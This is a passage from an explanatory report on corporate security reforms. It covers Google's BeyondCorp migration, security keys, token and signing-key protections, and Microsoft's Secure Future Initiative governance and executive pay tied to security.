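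To learn what the new network would break, Google sampled traffic across the company and compared it with the new network's rules. It found services that had supposedly been shut down but were still running for no clear purpose. It also found many people keeping files on shared servers that lacked strong encryption and authentication. Google moved those files to the users' own disks, with automatic backup, or to Google Drive.

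Meanwhile, the owners of internal applications put them behind the access proxy. At first, users could reach an application directly from the old network or through the proxy from elsewhere. Later, everyone had to use the proxy, even on the old network, so any problems with the proxy showed up before Google removed that network.

The engineers then used a program on each device to imitate the new network, as Ward describes:

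1. They chose a group of employees by job, location or the applications they used.
2. They ran the program in a mode that logged forbidden traffic but let it through, and looked for devices on which more than 99.9% of traffic complied over 30 days in a row.
3. Where the figure exceeded 99.99%, they switched the program to blocking forbidden traffic. An employee whose work broke could switch it back.
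4. After 30 successful days of blocking, they marked the device as ready for the new network, which it could join the next time it connected.

This was slow for any one person, but once the browser-based applications were behind the proxy, the automated process moved more than half of Google's devices within a year.

It also allowed dependence on the old network to grow, because new devices started there and people who had not moved could keep creating work that relied on it. So after fixing the most common problems, Google reversed the default. Site by site, it put every device on the new network unless the owner's job required an application that did not yet work there.

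Google withdrew VPN access in a similar way. New employees no longer got it automatically, though many requested it out of habit until Google began explaining BeyondCorp at their orientation. If someone with VPN access went 45 days without using a service that needed it, an automated email gave them 30 days' notice. In *BeyondCorp 5*, Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues (2017) hoped that this would eventually let Google shut the VPN down. Ward had reported in 2014 that most of the company's workflows were ready for BeyondCorp, so the last part of the migration took much longer than the first.

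### Exceptions that expired

Some applications, including hardware designers' drawing programs, could not move to the new network on schedule. Google let their users stay on the old network, but it gave each exception an owner and an expiry date that its systems enforced. It opened the new network to noncompliant services only if their teams had a concrete plan to fix them. King and colleagues recommend treating an exception that people keep renewing as a sign that the rule is not working.

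Google also sensibly put the pressure on the people who ran noncompliant applications. Osborn and colleagues wanted this because the employees who used those applications could do little about the noncompliance.

### Bad records and refused requests

The inventory caused some of the worst trouble. Staff mistyped serial numbers when new machines arrived. Repairs were harder to track because technicians moved parts from one computer to another, so a single record could describe two machines. Sometimes the only way to correct the record was to find the computers and read their labels.

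Under the old system a wrong serial number was mostly an accounting problem, but under BeyondCorp it could stop someone from working. Osborn and colleagues warn that errors affecting a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or thousands of employees out of applications they needed. Google added checks when staff entered data and ran invented devices through the system to check that it assigned them the right tier. The device records became the most accurate the company had ever had, and the share of devices with the latest patches rose.

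Employees also needed to know why the system had denied them access. By 2017 the proxy was returning about 12 million "access denied" pages a day, and even an experienced engineer might need several minutes to explain one. Google built a website that told users what was wrong and how to fix it, such as which group to join. The site hid some details from users on less trusted devices, because the same explanations would also have helped an attacker.

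A failure of BeyondCorp could have locked out the people who had to repair it. Google therefore kept ways to repair it that did not depend on the proxy, and let a very small group of staff restore the inventory to an earlier state.

Peck and colleagues report that BeyondCorp accounted for 0.8% of technical support issues at first and 0.3% later. It caused 30% fewer support issues than similar large changes to Google's internal systems. These figures are impressive for a change that affected everyone in the company, but they measure only disruption. Google's engineers believed BeyondCorp had substantially improved security, and its design gives good reason to agree, but their papers include no comparable figures for attacks it stopped or contained.

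### What managers contributed

Google's leaders probably helped most by continuing to support the project after Aurora was no longer news. Tishbi and colleagues say that the team won leaders' support very early, which let it ask many other groups for help, and that it kept checking that it still had that support. The team needed several years just to put most of the basics in place. A company that funds this kind of work one year at a time could easily stop after building the inventory, which takes a lot of effort and provides little protection if no application uses it.

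The team also had enough authority to make other teams change their work. A director made the policy decisions, a programme manager coordinated the engineers, and Google required all internal web services to move behind the proxy. Application owners could ask for more time, but could not keep their applications on the old network indefinitely.

Google's engineers made moving applications to the proxy easy enough that most owners had little reason to resist. Authority alone would have produced many grudging requests for exceptions. The engineers let owners set up their own applications, which cut the job to minutes, and the proxy took over encryption and balancing traffic between servers. As Google restricted the old network, most owners saw the proxy as the fastest way to keep their services available. Employees no longer had to start a VPN to work from home. Peck and colleagues roughly estimated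 that the time saved easily outweighed the cost of building BeyondCorp.

Google was lucky that the network it needed to abandon was also one its employees found annoying. Leaders can't always arrange this, because many security measures are inconvenient. The team also worked to make the change go smoothly by involving support technicians from the start, holding office hours and even printing laptop stickers. It learned to limit its announcements, because employees who disliked change overestimated how much it would affect them and asked for exemptions they didn't need.

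### Akamai's nine years

Aurora also hit Akamai, which delivers websites and video for other companies. The attackers took over the account of a domain administrator, who manages a company's computers centrally, and could then enter any of Akamai's systems. The data they were looking for did not exist, and Andy Ellis, who was Akamai's chief security officer, admits in *9 Years After* (2019) that the company was lucky.

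Ellis's team began by replacing administrator accounts that could log in to anything. The new accounts had limited access and were separate from the ones people used for ordinary work, so an attacker would need to exploit several mistakes, rather than one, to take over the company. Over the following years Akamai moved from passwords to its own single sign-on system, then to certificates, and later to approval requests sent to the user. By 2019 its approach was largely the same as Google's, with applications available only to people who needed them, wherever they were, though Ellis wrote that the work was still not finished.

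Akamai had also installed 802.1x in its offices, but Ellis came to regard this as "the wrong path". The company planned to throw out most of that work and run its office networks like those of an ordinary internet provider. Google had started with the same technology and found it valuable.

The two experiences conflict less than they seem to. Google used 802.1x to move devices between its old and new networks one at a time, so it could migrate gradually. Once every application checks the user and device for itself, it matters much less which computers can join the office network. Ellis thought Akamai would have been worse off without the attempt, because of what the team learned. His willingness to abandon years of work is also instructive, since a security chief who had to defend every earlier decision might have kept funding it.

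A company short of money should probably start by splitting up its few all-powerful accounts, as Akamai did, before listing every laptop, as Google did. Splitting up the accounts takes far less work, and it directly addresses how intruders gained access throughout Akamai.

### Companies that buy their software

Google had advantages that few companies share. It wrote many of its internal applications, and Peck and colleagues acknowledge that its preference for running them in a browser was somewhat unusual in the industry. It also made the browser, so it could build its own extension to route employees' traffic. Software from other companies often caused trouble because some programs could not present a certificate and others expected a direct connection to their servers. Google's engineers built encrypted tunnels for these programs. A hospital or manufacturer that buys nearly all its software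 would face the same problem far more often and have fewer engineers to solve it.

This objection was stronger in 2014 than it is now. By 2017, Google was selling parts of the system, and *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* (Saltonstall, 2017) promoted the approach to other businesses. Duo, which sells sign-in security, points out in *Moving Beyond the Perimeter* that many businesses already own several of the components. It suggests keeping the network perimeter and tightening security inside it, which is less frightening than removing the perimeter. Both companies profit if readers agree, but a business can buy a proxy and a sign-on system instead of building them.

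An AI lab cannot buy an accurate list of its devices, a decision about who needs which application, or the authority to make a reluctant department move. These are mostly management problems, and they took Google years even though it wrote so much of its own software.

A smaller company can also start with the few systems an intruder would want most, such as its code repository and administrators' tools, and move less sensitive ones, such as the café menu, later. King and colleagues suggest using device records in access decisions as a first milestone, since that alone keeps unknown devices away from a company's services. But the old network is still worth breaking into until the last important application has moved off it.

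## Replacing credentials and keys that can be stolen

BeyondCorp grants access based on credentials, so an intruder who steals the right ones can pass for an employee. The intruder might steal a password, an authentication token or, worst of all, the key that signs the tokens. After Aurora, Google began changing its credentials so that a stolen one would be less useful. Microsoft did much of the same work after Storm-0558.

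### Signing in with a security key

Phishing defeats passwords because people can type them into the wrong website. One-time codes from an app or a text message help less than they seem to, because a fake site can ask for the code as well and pass both to the real site before the code expires. Thieves can also trick a phone company into moving a victim's number to their own SIM card, as KrebsOnSecurity (2018) explained, and then receive any codes sent by text.

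A hardware security key is a small device, usually plugged into a USB port, that takes the place of the code. Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, in *Security Keys*, a 2016 paper on Google's design, assume that most people will fall for a good imitation of a familiar site. The device therefore does the checking:

1. When an employee registers the device with a site, it creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys for that site alone. The site stores the public key, and the device protects the private one.
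2. At each sign-in, the site sends a fresh random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser passes the challenge to the device in scrambled form, along with the address of the site it is actually connected to.
4. If the private key belongs to that address, the device waits for a touch and then signs the message. Otherwise it refuses.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key.

If an employee types a password into a copy of Google's sign-in page, the attacker can relay a genuine challenge from Google, but the browser reports the copy's address to the device, which has no key for it. In a presentation on the design, Czeskis puts the signed message in plain English. It begins "I promise a user is here" and includes the challenge and the site's address, so Google would reject a signature meant for any other site.

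This protection covers only the sign-in. Malware on the employee's computer can still copy the token the site issues afterwards, or act as the employee while the session is open. The device also has no screen, so someone who touches it to approve a payment cannot tell whether malware has changed the amount.

### What Google measured

Google gave security keys to more than 50,000 employees and compared them with one-time codes. Over two days, 3% of sign-ins with codes failed, while none with security keys did. The average sign-in, including typing the password, was also much faster with security keys, even though most of the codes came from a fairly convenient USB device that typed them at a touch. Security keys were faster partly because most employees received a tiny one that stayed in the laptop, and partly because the browser submitted the form for them. Lang and colleagues acknowledge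 that the sample may over-represent people who sign in often and have had the most practice.

Codes also caused more support incidents than security keys throughout the rollout. The paper divides both counts by the total number of employees, which made the keys look better early on, when few people had them. But codes still caused more incidents at the end, when the vast majority of employees had switched to keys. Google's support staff estimated that the switch saved thousands of hours a year.

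The devices cost about as much as the ones they replaced, but Google bought one for every computer, or roughly two per employee. At the $20 retail price that KrebsOnSecurity quoted for a basic model, buying two for each of 1,000 employees would cost $40,000. Google thought the time saved was worth more than the cost of the extra hardware.

The study could not measure the main benefit, because nobody can count the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Google offered better evidence in July 2018, when it told KrebsOnSecurity that nobody had successfully phished the work account of any of its more than 85,000 employees since early 2017. A spokesperson said, slightly more cautiously, that there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers". Google could have missed a takeover, and it gave no figure for earlier years, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Still, about 18 months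 without a known case is impressive for a company that foreign governments have strong reasons to attack, and the way the keys work explains it well.

Most Google employees had security keys by the end of 2015, but the company dates its clean record from early 2017, when it made them compulsory. That makes sense, because an attacker can ask an employee for a code as long as codes still work. A company that hands out security keys but leaves the old method switched on misses most of the protection.

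Microsoft is now removing the weaker sign-in methods from Entra ID, its sign-in system for business accounts. According to *Passkeys default in September; SMS/voice and SharePoint OTP retirements set Entra’s agenda* (2026), from the Microsoft documentation tracker Entra Diff, passkeys were to become the default on 1 September 2026. Passkeys work like security keys but can be stored on a phone or computer. Microsoft will retire its own text and voice codes on 1 February 2027.

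### Tokens that are hard to forge or replay

After a user signs in, their access depends on a token. Many tokens are stateless, meaning a service can check their signature and expiry date without consulting the system that issued them. This is quick, but the service will also accept a forged token signed with a stolen key. A stateful token has a unique identifier, which the identity system records in a database when it issues the token. The service then checks the token against that record. A forger with the signing key can produce a valid signature but can't add an identifier to the database, so the service rejects the forged token.

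Google told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the group behind Aurora had looked for login code and had tried to find out where companies kept the keys for login cookies, the tokens that browsers store. Google redesigned its own system to guard against the theft of such keys. It made tokens stateful as far as it could, accepted the remaining stateless ones for a shorter time, and automated key replacement wherever possible.

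Stateful tokens make every service depend on the database, so a database failure can lock out people whose tokens are genuine. They also do not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider for sign-in. The Board described an easier partial measure, in which the provider puts a proprietary detail into its genuine tokens and raises an alarm when a token lacks it. A careful forger might copy the detail, so the alarm is useful but unsafe as the only defence.

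None of this stops someone who steals a genuine token, since its entry is in the database. Tokens are usually bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A bound token works only in a particular session or for a particular request, often because the user's device must also prove that it holds a private key. The token that Storm-0558 took from the Affirmed engineer in 2021 would have been useless on another machine if Microsoft had bound it to the engineer's laptop. But the group had compromised that laptop and might have been able to use the token from there.

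Amazon's cloud service avoids bearer tokens for customer credentials. The customer's software signs each request, so someone who intercepts a request can at most repeat that action, which Amazon has designed to be harmless. Oracle requires each customer to have its own key pair for signing requests. The software at both ends must support these methods, which is much easier to arrange in a new service than in one that thousands of old applications already use.

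Binding alone would probably not have stopped the 2023 forgeries, since a thief with the signing key can usually make a token and bind it to their own device. But it would have helped the investigators, because some victims and responders spent a lot of time looking for stolen tokens before anyone knew the group was forging its own.

### Signing keys that expire and stay where they are

Rotation means replacing a signing key on a schedule and refusing tokens signed with the old one. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. The Board gave monthly replacement as an example, whereas the key that Storm-0558 used was about seven years old.

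Replacing a signing key can cause an outage. Every service must be able to recognize the new key before it receives a token signed with it, and must keep accepting the old key until the last genuine token has expired. The old key must then be removed completely. When Microsoft revoked the stolen key in June 2023, it also had to clear data stored by other systems, which might otherwise have kept accepting credentials derived from the key. Staff who do this by hand once every few years get little practice and have good reason to dread it. Automation makes the work routine, but someone still has to monitor it.

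A company can also limit what each key gives access to. Microsoft had one key that signed tokens for all its consumer accounts. If each customer had a separate key, a thief would get much less by stealing one. But the company would have many more keys to replace on time, which is hardly possible without automation.

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that protects the key by holding it and signing data internally. An application sends the device data and gets back only the signature. An intruder who takes over the application may be able to request signatures while the access lasts, but cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere. The key also never enters the application's memory, so it cannot end up in a crash dump, which is how Microsoft at first thought the 2016 key had leaked.

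Using hardware security modules for every signature in a very large service is slow and expensive, and the Board accepted that traditional modules might not be viable at some scales. Microsoft has since designed its own security chip, the Azure Integrated HSM, to protect keys inside each server.

When software has to handle secrets itself, a cloud company can run it in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the rest of the server. In Russinovich's (2026) summit slides, the machine first produces evidence of which code it is running. A separate service then checks that evidence, and the hardware module releases the secret only if the result satisfies a policy. If an administrator altered the code, the machine would therefore still run, but it would not receive its secrets.

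### One way to check a token

Every application that accepts a token must check that the signature is valid, that the token has not expired, and that the key is allowed to sign for that kind of account. Microsoft's applications used several code libraries to do this. Some did not do the last check properly, which is how a consumer key was used to open business mail. Having several libraries also slowed the repair, because Microsoft had to update several software packages and deploy them across its systems.

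If every application uses the same library, Microsoft can add or fix a rule in one place. But persuading hundreds of teams to replace code that appears to work is tedious, and a mistake in the shared library affects every application at once, so the library needs much more review than any single application would get.

### Microsoft's repairs since 2023

Microsoft's first plan, in November 2023, was to keep signing keys encrypted even during computation, SecurityWeek reported. The table shows Microsoft's own figures for its progress on this and related repairs.

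| Repair | Progress |
|---|---|
| Signing keys in hardware modules, with automatic rotation | In place for consumer and business accounts by September 2024 |
| Signing services on confidential virtual machines | Consumer service moved by April 2025; about 95% of the machines for business accounts by November 2025 |
| Business tokens for Microsoft's own applications checked by standard libraries | 73% in September 2024; 90% in April 2025; more than 94% in November 2025 |
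| Tokens checked against a record of issue | "High coverage for critical tokens" in November 2025, with no percentage |
| Narrower signing keys | In use for many types of key by November 2025 |
| Credentials isolated so that they cannot open a path between tenants or clouds | About 94% in April 2025; about 98% in November 2025; 98.7% in July 2026 |

The 73% figure and the September 2024 work on keys appear in TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. The later figures come from Microsoft's April 2025 update, its summary of the November 2025 report, and its *July 2026 SFI progress report*. The July 2026 report has no newer percentages for the signing machines or the libraries, and it lists three of the initiative's objectives as having reached their target.

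Microsoft made the first repair quickly, getting the long-delayed automation of consumer keys running within about 15 months of discovering the intrusion.

In April 2025 Microsoft said its work on keys addressed the routes that "we suspect" the attackers used. Hardware modules are a good choice when the actual route is unknown because they block many possible thefts at once, including ones no investigator has thought of. In its guidance, Microsoft similarly advises engineers to protect keys as if compromise can occur. It presents stateful validation partly as a way to detect forged tokens, which the State Department had to do in 2023.

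The percentage for the libraries probably makes the remaining risk look smaller than it is. It is a share of tokens, and a busy application accounts for far more tokens than an obscure one. The last 6% could include a great many old applications that few people use, and an attacker needs only one that gives access to something valuable. A count of applications, weighted by what each can access, would be a better measure of the remaining risk.

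### Why nobody at Google can act alone

An engineer's account is valuable to an intruder because the engineer can change programs and see data. Better credentials make the account harder to steal, but they don't protect against a bribed engineer or malware on an honest engineer's laptop. Google therefore does not let anyone change production code or reach sensitive data alone.

At Google, a second engineer has to approve an engineer's change before it joins the shared code. Google's build system then assembles the program and signs a record of the code it came from. Software called Borg runs programs across Google's data centres. When someone tries to start the program there, a system called Binary Authorization for Borg compares the signed record with the rules for the service. If the service enforces those rules, a program that an engineer has built privately on a laptop will not start,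 however senior the engineer is.

Google protects sensitive data and powerful administrative commands with what it calls multi-party authorisation. The requester must give a reason, a colleague must approve the request, and the system logs both. An intruder with one stolen account must therefore also deceive or compromise a second person.

Many companies have a policy of asking a second person to review code, but an engineer in a hurry can skip the review. Google's systems block unreviewed programs from running. This check cannot ensure that reviewers pay attention, and a reviewer who approves everything within seconds provides very little security. Controls on changing code also do not stop people from copying it. The Aurora intruders read the code of Google's login system, and only restrictions on reading would have prevented that.

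Microsoft has built some similar controls. Its code repositories now require a minimum number of approvers. It also asks for proof of presence, a check that a person is there when a change is submitted, so that malware with a stolen token cannot add code unnoticed. These checks covered 81% of production code branches in April 2025 and nearly all production code changes by that November. Microsoft has also reduced the number of people with permanent administrator rights, and people must now request extra access when they need it.

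Controls like these change behaviour without depending on vigilance. Training can teach 85,000 people to inspect web addresses, but one of them will be tired or distracted when a phishing attempt arrives. A security key protects that person as well as it protects a careful one. When Microsoft replaced keys by hand, the process stopped if people did nothing. Now that replacement is automatic, someone would have to switch it off deliberately, and a colleague could notice and question that.

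### Lost keys, emergencies and old systems

Employees who have lost their security key or not yet received one need another way to get access. If the help desk will restore access to anyone who knows an employee's date of birth, attackers will call the help desk. Registering two keys, which Google made possible by buying one per computer, avoids many calls from employees who have lost one. TechTarget reported that Microsoft had introduced video identity checks for 95% of its internal users by September 2024. These checks are slower than a few questions over the phone, but account recovery has to be about as secure as the sign-in it replaces.

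Requiring a second engineer's approval is harder in an emergency. A service may fail at night, when no one else is awake to approve the repair, or the approval system itself may have failed. Google lets engineers override its deployment check in such cases, a procedure it calls breakglass, and records each use for later review. An attacker could abuse the same override, so a company should give it to few people, send an alert whenever someone uses it, and have someone who was not involved review the reason afterwards. It should also track how often engineers use it. If use keeps rising, the ordinary procedure is probably too slow, and engineers are routinely using the override to avoid it.

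Old software causes the longest delays because much of it cannot use the new credentials. KrebsOnSecurity found that Google's Advanced Protection, an optional set of stricter controls that uses security keys, blocked outside email programs such as Thunderbird and Outlook. A person can stop using an email program, but a company may have a payroll system or a factory machine that accepts only a password and cannot be replaced quickly.

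By November 2025, Microsoft itself had stopped using one such system, Active Directory Federation Services, in the environment where its employees do their daily work. This was some eight years after Andrew Harris had warned about the sign-in product.

Security keys also can't protect programs that sign in to other programs, because nobody is there to touch the key. Engineers have traditionally given these programs long-lived passwords and stored them in code or settings files, where an intruder can find them. Microsoft is replacing these passwords with managed identities, credentials that its cloud issues and renews without showing them to anyone. By April 2025 it had also restricted 4.4 million managed identities to specific network locations. This brings back some of the reliance on location that Google spent a decade removing from its office network, but only as an additional condition,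 so an attacker needs both the credential and access to an allowed location.

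## Holding executives and engineers accountable

Automatic key replacement protects a company only while its leaders fund it and stop busy teams from switching it off. The published review of the 2023 intrusion does not identify who stopped the replacement of Microsoft's consumer signing keys. Under the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), Microsoft has made specific people accountable for such decisions and tied part of their pay to security. The written responsibilities are fairly clear, but the sums at stake for its top executives are small.

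### Who answers for what

Smith told Congress in June 2024 that Nadella had taken overall responsibility for Microsoft's security himself. This makes sense because disputes between security and product teams often cross divisions, and the chief executive has authority over all of them. Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024) describes the rest of the accountability structure.

| Person or group | Responsibility |
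|---|---|
| Board of directors | Receives an update on SFI every quarter |
| Satya Nadella, chief executive | Has overall accountability for security |
| Senior leadership team | Reviews SFI's progress, weekly at first |
| Igor Tsyganskiy, chief information security officer (CISO) | Reports cyber risk and compliance to the leadership team and the board |
| Cybersecurity Governance Council, made up of the CISO and deputy CISOs | Takes responsibility for the company's overall cyber risk and helps decide which security work comes first |
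| Deputy CISOs | Each answer for one engineering division or security function |

Smith said the leadership team spent part of each weekly meeting on one of SFI's six areas of engineering work, so it would review each area about every six weeks if it took them in turn. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) reports that the reviews were biweekly by April 2025, presumably meaning every two weeks. Executives may need fewer meetings once a programme is running well, or they may be losing interest, and we can't tell which from the schedule alone.

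Microsoft started with 13 deputy CISOs, for areas including Azure, identity, gaming and artificial intelligence. One covers core systems together with mergers and acquisitions. That combination makes sense because Storm-0558 got in through an acquired company in 2021. Microsoft later added a deputy for business applications, and by November 2025 it had added three more, for European regulation, internal operations, and partners and suppliers.

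The deputies for engineering divisions report into those divisions, while the deputies for security functions report to the CISO. A deputy inside Azure can hear about a risky plan while it is still easy to change, and probably understands the system better than someone from a central team would. But that deputy also works for the people whose schedule a security objection would delay. Microsoft had trouble with a similar arrangement in 2001, when its Security Response Center was part of Windows Server marketing. The council helps somewhat by giving every deputy regular contact with the CISO and with colleagues who do not work for the same division head.

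By April 2025 Microsoft had also completed a full inventory of its security risks. A central register like this lets executives compare an old sign-in system in one division with an unpatched server in another. It also makes a postponed repair less likely to be forgotten when the manager who postponed it changes jobs. For that to work, each entry needs an owner and a deadline for review.

### One disputed risk

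Suppose that automatic key replacement causes an outage, as the manual process did in 2021, and the team running the signing system wants to suspend it. Microsoft's reporting lines imply roughly the following route:

1. The team asks for a suspension. Microsoft requires automatic replacement and tracks compliance with its security standards on dashboards, so the system should soon show up as noncompliant.
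2. The deputy CISO for identity, who answers for that area, objects. The two sides might agree on a suspension of two weeks and a date for the repair.
3. If they cannot agree, the deputy takes the dispute to the Governance Council, which sets priorities together with SFI's engineering leaders.
4. If the council cannot settle it either, the CISO reports the risk to the senior leadership team.
5. Nadella accepts the risk or orders the team to resume replacing keys. The directors may hear about it in their next quarterly update.

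Very few disputes can go to Nadella. Microsoft has more than 100,000 engineers, product managers and designers, who modify over 500,000 work items a day. Teams and their deputies therefore have to settle nearly every disagreement themselves. Microsoft's description of the structure does not specify how large a risk a deputy may accept or how long the acceptance lasts. The description also does not explicitly give deputies the power to stop a release.

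The older Security Development Lifecycle had a stricter written rule, which sent such disputes to two named executives. Microsoft could combine that rule with expiring exceptions like Google's. For example, a deputy could accept a risk for up to a month, and the division head would have to sign for anything longer.

Andrew Harris spent years trying to get Microsoft to act on a weakness in its sign-in product. Under this structure, an engineer in his position could now go to the deputy CISO for identity, and then to the CISO if the deputy sided with the product team. It is doubtful that this would have helped Harris, because a deputy inside the division could have felt the same commercial pressure he described.

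### How much pay depends on security

In May 2024 Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security, and its board settled the details in June. For the company's 16 most senior people, one-third of the individual performance part of the annual bonus has depended on security since July 2024.

The one-third weight for security applies only to the individual-performance part of the bonus, and the bonus is only part of an executive's pay. If individual performance determined 30% of the bonus, security would determine 10% of it. If the bonus were worth 20% of the executive's pay, security would then determine 2% of the pay.

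The real figures come from Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), the document a US company sends its shareholders before the annual meeting. Individual performance determines 30% of Nadella's bonus and 50% of the other named executives' bonuses. The table shows security's share for three of the five executives whose pay the company published, based on what they would earn for meeting their targets exactly. It assumes that security counts for a third of each executive's individual performance, as the rule requires.

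| | Satya Nadella, chief executive | Amy Hood, chief financial officer | Takeshi Numoto, chief marketing officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | $1 million | $0.8 million |
| Target bonus | $7.5 million | $2.5 million | $1.6 million |
| Target stock award | $50 million | $19.5 million | $7.1 million |
| Total target pay | $60 million | $23 million | $9.5 million |
| Security's share of the bonus | 10% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
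| Amount that depends on security | $750,000 | $417,000 | $267,000 |
| Security's share of total target pay | 1.25% | 1.8% | 2.8% |

The share of pay that depends on security is more than twice as large for Microsoft's chief marketing officer as for its chief executive, Satya Nadella, who is responsible for security across the company. This is because Nadella receives most of his pay in stock, and the size of his stock award depends on four measures of revenue growth, adjusted for how Microsoft's shares perform against those of other large companies. None of these measures covers security. Growth in revenue from Xbox content and services accounts for 15% of the award, or $7.5 million at target, which is ten times the amount of his pay that depends on security.

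Nadella's stock would lose value if a serious breach hurt Microsoft's share price, but his experience since 2023 suggests that this is a weak deterrent. His pay nearly doubled in the two years after Storm-0558 read officials' mail, mainly because his stock awards grew. Coacci (2025) noted that Microsoft's shares had doubled in three years.

The board also made room for security in the bonus formula by merging two categories, one for products and strategy and one for customers and other stakeholders. The part of Nadella's bonus that depends on revenue and profit remained far larger, at 70%.

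### What the board awarded

Nadella's published pay figures are for financial years ending in June. The first three totals in the table come from Fox Business' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's annual pay climbs to $96.5M*, and the last comes from Constantin (2026), *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*.

| Financial year | Nadella's total pay | What happened to the bonus |
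|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $48.5 million | The security rule did not yet exist |
| 2024 | $79.1 million | Nadella asked for a cut of more than half after the cyberattacks |
| 2025 | $96.5 million | The board scored Nadella's work on security at 140% of target |
| 2026 | $90.6 million | A 5% fall in Xbox content revenue helped reduce it |

Pringle (2024) reported that Nadella himself asked for the 2024 cut because of the attacks on Microsoft, and that his total pay still rose by more than 60%. The rise was about $30.6 million, roughly four times his target bonus. He did give up money, which few chief executives volunteer to do, but a system of accountability should not depend on the person it covers asking for a penalty. The new formula was meant to leave less to his discretion.

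In 2025, the first year under the new rule, the independent directors scored Nadella at 140% for security, 155% for culture and 160% for products, customers and stakeholders, each out of a possible 200%. The security score earned him $1.05 million, about 1% of his total pay. If the directors had scored security as highly as products, he would have received another $150,000. With a security score of zero, he would still have earned more than $95 million.

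Most of the directors' reasons for the score describe effort or good works. The directors credited Nadella with dedicating the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to SFI, a figure that Smith had given Congress three weeks before the financial year began. They also mentioned a security programme for European governments and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. The reason closest to an engineering result is "quantifiable progress" in all six areas of SFI, but their explanation includes no numbers for it. A shareholder cannot tell from this explanation what Nadella would have had to do to score 100%, or what would have brought the score below that.

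For the other four named executives, the company published only an average of the three individual categories. Hood, Smith and Judson Althoff, who runs the commercial business, each averaged 156.67%, and Numoto averaged 140%. Any of them could have scored poorly on security and made up for it in the other two categories. The proxy statement does not report the pay of the remaining 11 people covered by the rule.

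In 2026 Nadella's pay fell by about 6%. Constantin, citing The Information, attributed part of the lower cash bonus to Xbox. Shareholders are due to vote on the package on 8 December.

### A security goal for every employee

Microsoft extended the principle to its whole workforce in July 2024, when it made security a "Core Priority" in every employee's performance review. The following month Kathleen Hogan, the chief people officer, explained the policy in an internal memo that The Verge obtained. TechSpot reported that employees who paid too little attention to security could lose out on promotions, raises and bonuses.

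Employees define their own security priority as part of the review. This makes sense in a company that employs both cryptographers and lawyers, but it also lets people choose something easy. One engineer might promise to remove every stored password from a service by March, while another might promise to complete a training course. Both would have a security priority, but only the first would have to take time away from building new features.

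By April 2025 Microsoft had linked reviews to the adoption of security standards, according to CIO Dive. This is a better basis for judging engineers because Microsoft requires each standard to apply to specific code or infrastructure, so a manager can check whether a service meets it without relying on the engineer's description. The standards are less useful for judging employees who do not run any systems. For them, a goal about reporting suspicious messages or handling customers' data properly may be the most a company can ask.

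Evidence that the reviews changed anyone's career or any product's schedule is much harder to find. Microsoft does not appear to have published how many people lost a promotion or a raise over security, or how many launches its deputy CISOs have delayed. Windows Recall is the best-known product that Microsoft delayed for security after Nadella's memo, but it was first postponed in June 2024, before the new reviews began.

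In September 2026 Microsoft's leaders told Cybersecurity Dive that the effort to improve the company's security culture was producing results (Geller 2026, *Accountability, oversight and AI*). They see decisions that outsiders do not, but they also designed the programme, and the most senior of them earn part of their bonus from its success. A single case of a product manager who missed a launch date because of a security objection and was still promoted would be more persuasive, particularly to other product managers.

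### A new security chief

On 4 February 2026 Nadella replaced Charlie Bell, who had built Microsoft's security organisation and helped launch SFI. Hayete Gallot took over as executive vice president for security, reporting to Nadella. She had most recently been president of customer experience at Google Cloud, and had earlier spent more than 15 years at Microsoft in engineering and sales. Ales Holecek became chief architect for security under her.

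The change does not look like a punishment. Nadella wrote in *Updates in two of our core priorities* that he and Bell had planned it for some time because Bell wanted to stop managing an organisation and work as an engineer. Bell moved to a role in engineering quality that also reports to Nadella.

Gallot's job includes a large business that sells security products to other companies, and Nadella's note was mostly about that business. He praised its customer growth and made Gallot accountable for planning its products. He mentioned SFI only when thanking Bell, and did not name anyone to take over Bell's part in it. This may mean little, since the CISO and the deputies already had their own responsibilities. The omission is still odd, because the announcement was about Microsoft's top security job and the company had promised to put its own security first.

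In July, PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Gallot had replaced senior executives and combined engineering teams, with several hundred layoffs. She was reportedly cutting back some older products and putting more effort into AI tools, partly to win spending that was going to Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft declined to comment.

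The account does not suggest that Microsoft laid off people who protect the company itself, only people who build security products for customers. But one executive now has to meet sales goals for security products while maintaining Microsoft's own defences, as Bell did, and the sales goals are much easier to measure. A reorganisation also tends to move the people responsible for unfinished repairs, so a risk register is most useful then, provided someone updates it.

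Security also now shares the top of Nadella's list of priorities. In May 2024 he told staff to put it above everything else. Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) lists security, quality and AI innovation as core priorities and calls the first two non-negotiable. The company still used the slogan "security above all else" in its July 2026 progress report. An engineer who has to choose between a security repair and an AI launch can cite either the 2024 order or the 2025 letter in support of the repair, but the order was clearer.

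### Whether incentives help

The best argument for tying rewards to security is that Microsoft's old rewards seem to have drawn engineers away from it. If the former employees who spoke to ProPublica were right about how Azure rewarded new features, an engineer who spent three months repairing an old system was taking a career risk. The new reviews at least let that engineer cite the repair, and they give managers a reason to assign it.

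The amounts are probably too small to change an executive's decisions on their own. Someone with a pay target of $60 million is unlikely to delay a major product for a fraction of $750,000. The rule may still have some effect because the directors now have to discuss Nadella's security record every year and publish a score, which a journalist or shareholder can question. Tying a larger share of pay to security would make the score matter more, but it would also make it more tempting to choose measures that are easy to meet.

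That temptation is the main argument against such incentives. People can retire unused applications, finish courses and write down modest goals without making an intruder's work much harder. Microsoft acknowledged in September 2024 that developers tend to "work-around" security requirements that slow them down. It responded by making the secure way of working the easy one. Teams start new projects from templates that already meet the standards, automated checks keep the projects compliant, and an inventory identifies older systems that still need work. For routine engineering, this probably does more than the reviews, because it works even when people don't care about their security goal. Managers still have to decide whether to delay a launch or spend a year replacing an old sign-in system, so their incentives matter most for such decisions.

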